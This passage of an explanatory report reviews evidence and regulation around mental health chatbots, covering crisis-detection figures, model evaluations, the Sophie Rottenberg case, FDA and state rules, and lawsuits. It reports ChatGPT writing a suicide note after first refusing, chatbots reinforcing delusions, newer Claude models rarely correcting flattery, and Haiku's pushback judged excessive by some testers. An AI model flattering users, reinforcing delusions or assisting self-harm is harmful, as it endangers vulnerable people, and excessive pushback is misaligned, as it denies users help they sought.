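Hull and colleagues similarly compare Ash's users with published estimates that 12.5% of people recover from depressive symptoms without treatment and that digital treatments have a placebo effect of 0.28. They find that Ash's users did better than both. This makes it less likely that Ash had no effect, but the estimates come from other people in other circumstances. The researchers call for randomised trials.

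The average also covers a wide range of results. About 48% of participants hardly improved, 42% improved gradually and 10% improved quickly. Among those who improved, people who used Ash more tended to improve more, but feeling better may also have given them the energy to keep using it.

The study recorded 7,493 sessions, and the classifiers flagged 76 (1%) for possible crisis content, even though people with active suicidal thoughts could not join. Excluding them at the start therefore doesn't remove the need to watch for danger later.

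### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis?

ChatGPT has far more users than Ash. The table gives OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies these estimates to 900 million weekly users, the figure in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
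|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures describe what people write, and are not diagnoses or counts of people harmed by ChatGPT. They are also weekly. If the same people show suicidal intent every week, the yearly number would be close to 1.35 million, but if they are mostly different people, it would be many times higher.

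The estimates could be too low or too high. The 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint. False alarms raise it. Suppose that 0.05% of users discuss suicidal plans, and that a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would report 0.15%, three times the true figure, despite a specificity of 99.9%. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its numbers, but it does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity alongside them.

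### What companies report about newer models

OpenAI published these estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. It compared the new version with the August version, using automated tests and real conversations, and had clinicians compare the new version with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Automated test score, August to October | Fall in poor replies in real conversations | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
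|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | About 80% | 42% |

All three methods suggest a real improvement. The figures for real conversations are the most relevant, but they are estimates of how often replies broke OpenAI's own rules, and the company doesn't give the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies to people showing suicidal intent went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.35 million people received one reply a week, about 47,000 would still get a poor reply in the first case and fewer than 5,000 in the second.

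The test scores can't fill this gap, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further change to ChatGPT, which can now use "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. These could help when a request seems harmless on its own but is worrying in light of an earlier chat. In internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies increased by 50%. In tests across separate conversations, they increased by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update contains no new estimate of how many users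 are in crisis.

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters, reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Time spent is a poor measure of risk, because a teenager can disclose suicidal thoughts in two minutes.

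On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that, in tests with more than a dozen accounts, ChatGPT's alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

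Anthropic, which makes Claude, has not published a comparable count of users in crisis, but in December 2025 it reported a test in which newer models continued real chats about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles. Users had shared these chats through a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

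The newer models did much worse in a similar test of flattery and excessive agreement, which used a broader set of old chats. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to training Haiku to push back more, though some testers found its pushback excessive.

Outside researchers seldom see records of real use. For an evaluation published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make simulated users more realistic. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 AI model versions, newer models were much better at responding to obvious crises, but they still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, for example in creative writing or role play about suicide.

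### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has spoken publicly about her death and gave NPR the almost 1,800-page record of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT.

Rottenberg left her job as a health policy analyst in 2024 to travel. That autumn, she became anxious, had trouble sleeping and moved in with her parents. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist, and her parents put her in touch with doctors about her physical health. Her parents, therapist and best friend did not know how serious her suicidal thoughts were. The friend came across the ChatGPT record about six months after Rottenberg's death, according to RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*.

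Much of the record consists of ordinary requests. Rottenberg asked for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. She also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and told it she was having suicidal thoughts. It called her brave and advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact the 988 crisis line. It is not known whether she called. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note but later wrote the one she left for her parents. The conversations took place before the release of GPT-5.

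The reply that mentioned 988 would count as a success by the Ash audit's measure, but the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the record for NPR, found gaps in it. She would have first asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when they began and what had happened just before. She also noticed shame that ChatGPT did not recognise, and thought it should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

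Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University wants a trained person to be able to join such a conversation. She considers ChatGPT's trusted contact feature only a small step, because a user can switch to an account with no trusted contact, and a friend who declines the role may add to the user's distress. If a counsellor could join the chat, the user would not need to make a call, though Rottenberg might not have wanted to talk to a counsellor either.

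### What one person's record can reveal

Rottenberg's record shows that someone can tell a chatbot what she hides from her therapist and a close, well-informed family. Researchers would also have missed her suicidal thoughts if they had studied only her therapist's notes, and might have missed them if they had read only a few of her chats, since some were just about recipes.

Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to the people around her and might still be alive. This is plausible, since talking to a program may bring someone just enough relief to put off talking to a person. But the record can't show what would have happened otherwise. People also hid suicidal thoughts from their families before chatbots existed, and Rottenberg might have told nobody.

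A single death also can't show how often such deaths occur or whether chatbots cause more of them. As with psychosis, some users would be affected even if ChatGPT had no influence. Suppose that 90,000 of its 900 million users would die by suicide each year without it. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, another 4,500 people would die, but their chat records might look much like those of the other 90,000. If it lowered the risk by 5%, it would prevent 4,500 deaths, but journalists could rarely identify these cases as they can actual deaths, because most of the people saved would never know that ChatGPT had helped.

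Collections of harmful chats have the same limitation. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. Because the researchers started with people who had delusions, their results can't show how common such reinforcement is among all users.

Hospital records are a better starting point, because researchers can count cases among a known group of patients. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode of psychosis. This may mean that people are most vulnerable when they first become ill. But first-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more, or their doctors may ask them more often about possible triggers. To find out,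 the centre would need to ask all its patients with psychosis about their chatbot use, including those whose delusions are unrelated to AI.

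## What evidence do regulators and courts demand?

In the United States, a company has to show that a mental health chatbot is safe and effective only if it offers the chatbot to diagnose or treat an illness. It usually doesn't have to show this for a similar program offered for managing stress. As of November 2026, no chatbot had met the standard for diagnosing or treating mental illness. Courts usually get involved after someone claims that a chatbot has done harm.

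### A medical device or a wellness product?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that a product's status depends first on its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA can infer that intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and the way the company distributes it, so a notice that an app "is not therapy" doesn't settle whether the app is a device.

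The examples in this table come from that document and from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document issued in January.

| What the maker offers | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Help with relaxing or managing stress | Wellness product |
| A record of sleep, work and exercise that may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness product |
| A "skill of the day" for people with a diagnosis to use when anxiety rises | Device, but low-risk, so the FDA does not enforce its requirements |
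| Treatment for an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy, and a device |

Two apps could run the same model and teach the same breathing exercise, but only the one sold as a treatment for anxiety disorder would need evidence that it works. The FDA warns that its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The agency also doesn't intend to check whether makers of low-risk wellness products follow the device rules, including the duty to report adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that researchers rarely supply the missing information.

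A wellness product must also be low-risk. The FDA's examples of risky products are physical, such as implants, lasers and tanning lamps, and none of its nine worked examples of wellness products is a chatbot. A chatbot that can reinforce a delusion might reasonably fail this test, but the guidance gives its maker little help in deciding whether it does. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that the whole distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The study of Ash users supports her point, because it excluded people with active suicidal thoughts and some sessions still contained signs of a possible crisis.

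General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules because their makers don't offer them as treatment. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox News that the agency would not take action over a single inaccurate result from a product that simply provides information, such as ChatGPT or Google. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that he still wanted to guard against major safety concerns.

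Martin, writing for a health law centre at Harvard, argues that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, does more than provide information. In Martin's view, its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms, and the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device. If the FDA agreed, OpenAI would have to defend the service's design and use as well as its description.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

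On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives advice but doesn't make rules, about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

The FDA presented a hypothetical case. An adult with major depression has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software, so a doctor prescribes an LLM therapy chatbot to use alone at home. The FDA then asked how the advice would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, if it also made the diagnosis, if it treated several conditions, or if its users were 21 or younger.

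The committee wanted stronger trials than most published so far. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members thought a waitlist might not be an ideal control. They also wanted trials that excluded few patients, measured daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and counted the safety problems the chatbot missed. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps.

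The FDA's briefing for the meeting describes a control that should match the device in everything except its therapeutic element, including how long people use it. The control has to be this strict because people in behavioural health trials often improve on a dummy treatment. The trials of Therabot, Limbic Care and ChatMind do not meet this standard. They can still be useful, since the researchers were not necessarily seeking FDA authorisation, but a company could not assume that a similar trial would be enough to get it.

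The committee recommended clear ways for patients and clinicians to report problems, and monitoring for overuse and for changes in the chatbot's behaviour after updates. Makers of regulated devices already have to report certain adverse events, while patients and clinicians may do so voluntarily. Voluntary reports will probably miss much of the harm from a chatbot, because a patient whose depression gets worse may have no reason to suspect it.

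The committee wanted much of the preparation for human escalation done before the first conversation. A clinician would examine the patient, check for physical causes and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. The app could include a one-tap button for further help, and the prescriber would be able to see how the patient was using the app. This goes further than showing a helpline number, but it depends on a clinician having time to check the patient's use. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts.

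Committee members saw much more risk in selling a chatbot without a prescription. They would consider it only for people with mild depression, and only with evidence that unsupervised use worked as well as supervised use. That would take a trial with hundreds of people in each group, because ruling out a small difference requires a large sample. Members also thought that current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot would need to do both to diagnose depression by itself. For people aged 21 or younger, they wanted large trials run with child specialists and were strongly uncomfortable with unsupervised use.

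### What has the FDA done since?

The FDA has not authorised a chatbot for mental healthcare, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026. The report adds that two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation.

The FDA has cleared an app that talks to patients through an LLM and another that treats a serious mental illness, but it has not yet cleared one that does both. The first, cleared in December 2025, is UpDoc, a diabetes app. According to the law firm Steptoe, fixed rules, not the LLM, calculate the insulin dose under a plan from the patient's own doctor. The second, cleared in October 2026, is Motivista, a prescription app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz,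 2026) reports that the app had been through a phase 3 trial and is for use alongside a clinician's care.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. Under its approach, risk would depend on what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and on what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low on both, while one that decides by itself whether a suicidal patient needs urgent care would rank high.

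This approach is based on what a chatbot does rather than whether it is purpose-built or general-purpose, which makes sense because either kind can find itself in use by someone in crisis. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency did not explain which functions would count as devices. Without that explanation, the risk scale doesn't bring ChatGPT under the rules.

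The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency says on its page about the paper that it has not changed its policy. It received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington's lawyers think formal rules could take months or years.

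### Therapy by phone, before authorisation

In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets selected companies offer devices to patients in a new Medicare payment programme without the usual authorisation. In return, the companies must collect and report data on the results. MedTech Dive reports that two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, joined in August 2026.

Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides CBT in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, and a clinician remains responsible for each patient. This is close to what the advisory committee wanted for early testing. But the committee had asked for few exclusions, and Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Excluding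 them is safer for now, but the results won't show how the service would work for them.

Innolitics, which sells advice to companies seeking authorisation, argues in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) that by admitting Unpacked to the TEMPO pilot, the FDA has agreed that there is enough clinical evidence to put the device on the market. But the FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot, so patients should not take selection as approval.

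The best published evidence on Limbic's technology is a study of 227 volunteers in *Nature Medicine*, described by Innolitics. Each volunteer had one session with a human CBT therapist, an LLM alone, or an LLM inside Limbic's system of checks and instructions. Clinicians rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without knowing which type of session they were reading. Limbic's system averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the LLMs alone, and also scored higher than the therapists. This is good evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, and rating whole sessions avoids the main weakness of single-reply tests. The study doesn't show whether patients get better over a course of treatment.

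The study's risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of real risks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector with this score could catch 90% of risks with 56% of its alarms correct, or catch 56% of risks with 90% of its alarms correct. It would miss 10 of every 100 people at risk in the first case and 44 in the second, so a regulator would need the two shares reported separately.

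The pilot may reveal faults that did not appear among the 227 volunteers, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of any improvement is due to Unpacked. Medicare's programme also pays for results, so it could pay for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

### What do the state laws require?

While the FDA deliberates, US states have passed their own laws. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 of which became law. The table covers five earlier laws as passed in 2025.

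| State | What the law covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide it. They may use AI for support tasks, but not to hold therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own |
| Nevada | AI for mental healthcare | Companies may not offer AI programmed to do a therapist's work, or claim that it can |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the law restricts advertising and the sale of users' data |
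| California | Companion chatbots | Operators must have and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services |
| New York | AI companions | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and must regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person |

None of these laws requires a trial showing that a chatbot relieves symptoms. Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy regardless of the evidence, so a successful trial would not by itself make an autonomous AI therapist legal there. Utah comes closest to asking for evidence. It gives companies a possible legal defence if they file a policy that covers, among other things, testing to ensure that their chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional.

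From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These figures will be hard to interpret, because a company that makes more referrals per user may have a larger share of users in danger, a better detector or more false alarms. The count also doesn't show whether users contacted the crisis services.

California's law can apply to general-purpose chatbots because it defines a companion partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. This definition fits how people use these chatbots, since they also turn to them for personal and emotional conversations (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Whether the Illinois law applies depends more on if someone is offering therapy. After it passed, Ash's maker blocked access in the state and told users that the law left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm", Fortune (2025)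 reports. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but people in Illinois could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

A company operating nationwide now has to follow several sets of rules. In *Governing AI for Mental Health*, Aldhalimi argues for a single federal framework. That would be simpler, but Congress could set weaker requirements than the strictest states have.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

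The UK also starts with a product's purpose. Its medicines and devices regulator said in 2025 guidance that digital mental health software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough to serve that purpose. A simple digital leaflet would not do enough. Devices in Class IIa, a medium-risk category, need an independent assessment before sale. Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in this class, according to Fierce Healthcare. The certificate shows that the product met the device rules for its stated purpose, not that it works as well as a therapist.

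In Europe too, a company takes on more duties if it describes its chatbot as a treatment. The EU's AI Act adds human oversight and transparency requirements for AI it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. These requirements will not apply to such devices until August 2027 at the earliest. A chatbot sold for general conversation would usually fall outside the high-risk category, but its provider would still have to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, whatever the product's purpose.

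### What can a court establish?

A regulator decides before sale whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for patients in general. A court usually decides whether a company is legally responsible for harm that has already happened. In a typical US civil case, the person suing has to show that the product probably caused or contributed to the harm. A full chat record can help, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, as with Sophie Rottenberg's death.

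State attorneys general can also sue over what a company told the public. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. None of these claims is a court finding.

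If the states can prove that OpenAI misled the public, they may not need to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The most useful evidence may then be records of what the company knew about ChatGPT's failure rates when it called the product safe. Outside researchers have little access to such records, but a court can order a company to hand them over.

FDA authorisation could make some lawsuits harder to win. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the advisory committee that companies might use it to defend themselves against claims from people their chatbots had harmed. For devices that pass the agency's strictest review, the US Supreme Court has ruled that federal law blocks many claims under state law. Devices cleared as similar to an existing one generally get much less protection. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team said that developers should bear most of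 the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Another speaker, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily, noted that responsibility now usually falls on whoever provides the tool to patients, which could be a clinic.

### Would strict rules leave people worse off?

Strict rules can remove the products whose makers try hardest to follow them. Woebot closed its app in 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said LLMs had advanced faster than the agency could work out how to regulate them. After the closure, users could still turn to ChatGPT but not to Woebot, whose staff had written most of its replies in advance. Jacobson, who has an interest in Therabot's success, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie each chatbot to one diagnosis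 or require a prescription.

This argument assumes that purpose-built chatbots are better than the general-purpose ones people would use instead. There is little evidence that they relieve symptoms better, since ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well against depression in a small trial. The evidence that they are safer is somewhat stronger, though Ash's good test results came mostly from its maker's own researchers. It is also unclear whether people without a chatbot would be worse off, since some might turn to a friend or a doctor.

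Loose rules create a different problem because companies can profit from appearing to offer treatment without showing that they do. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which made Ash, told the committee that wellness chatbots can be low-risk under existing rules and do not need overly prescriptive new ones. Zuckerman and Abrams wanted rigorous trials for AI therapy, and Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could treat mental illness. Therabot's trial provides some evidence of benefit, but it compared the chatbot only with a waitlist, so it doesn't answer Trainum's objection.

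The rules also affect whether anyone pays for better evidence. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to cover FDA-cleared prescription apps but do not yet cover chatbots that work without a clinician. That gives companies a reason to run a proper trial, but a weaker one if they can sell the same chatbot to the public as a wellness product, because a trial costs money and might show that the chatbot doesn't work.
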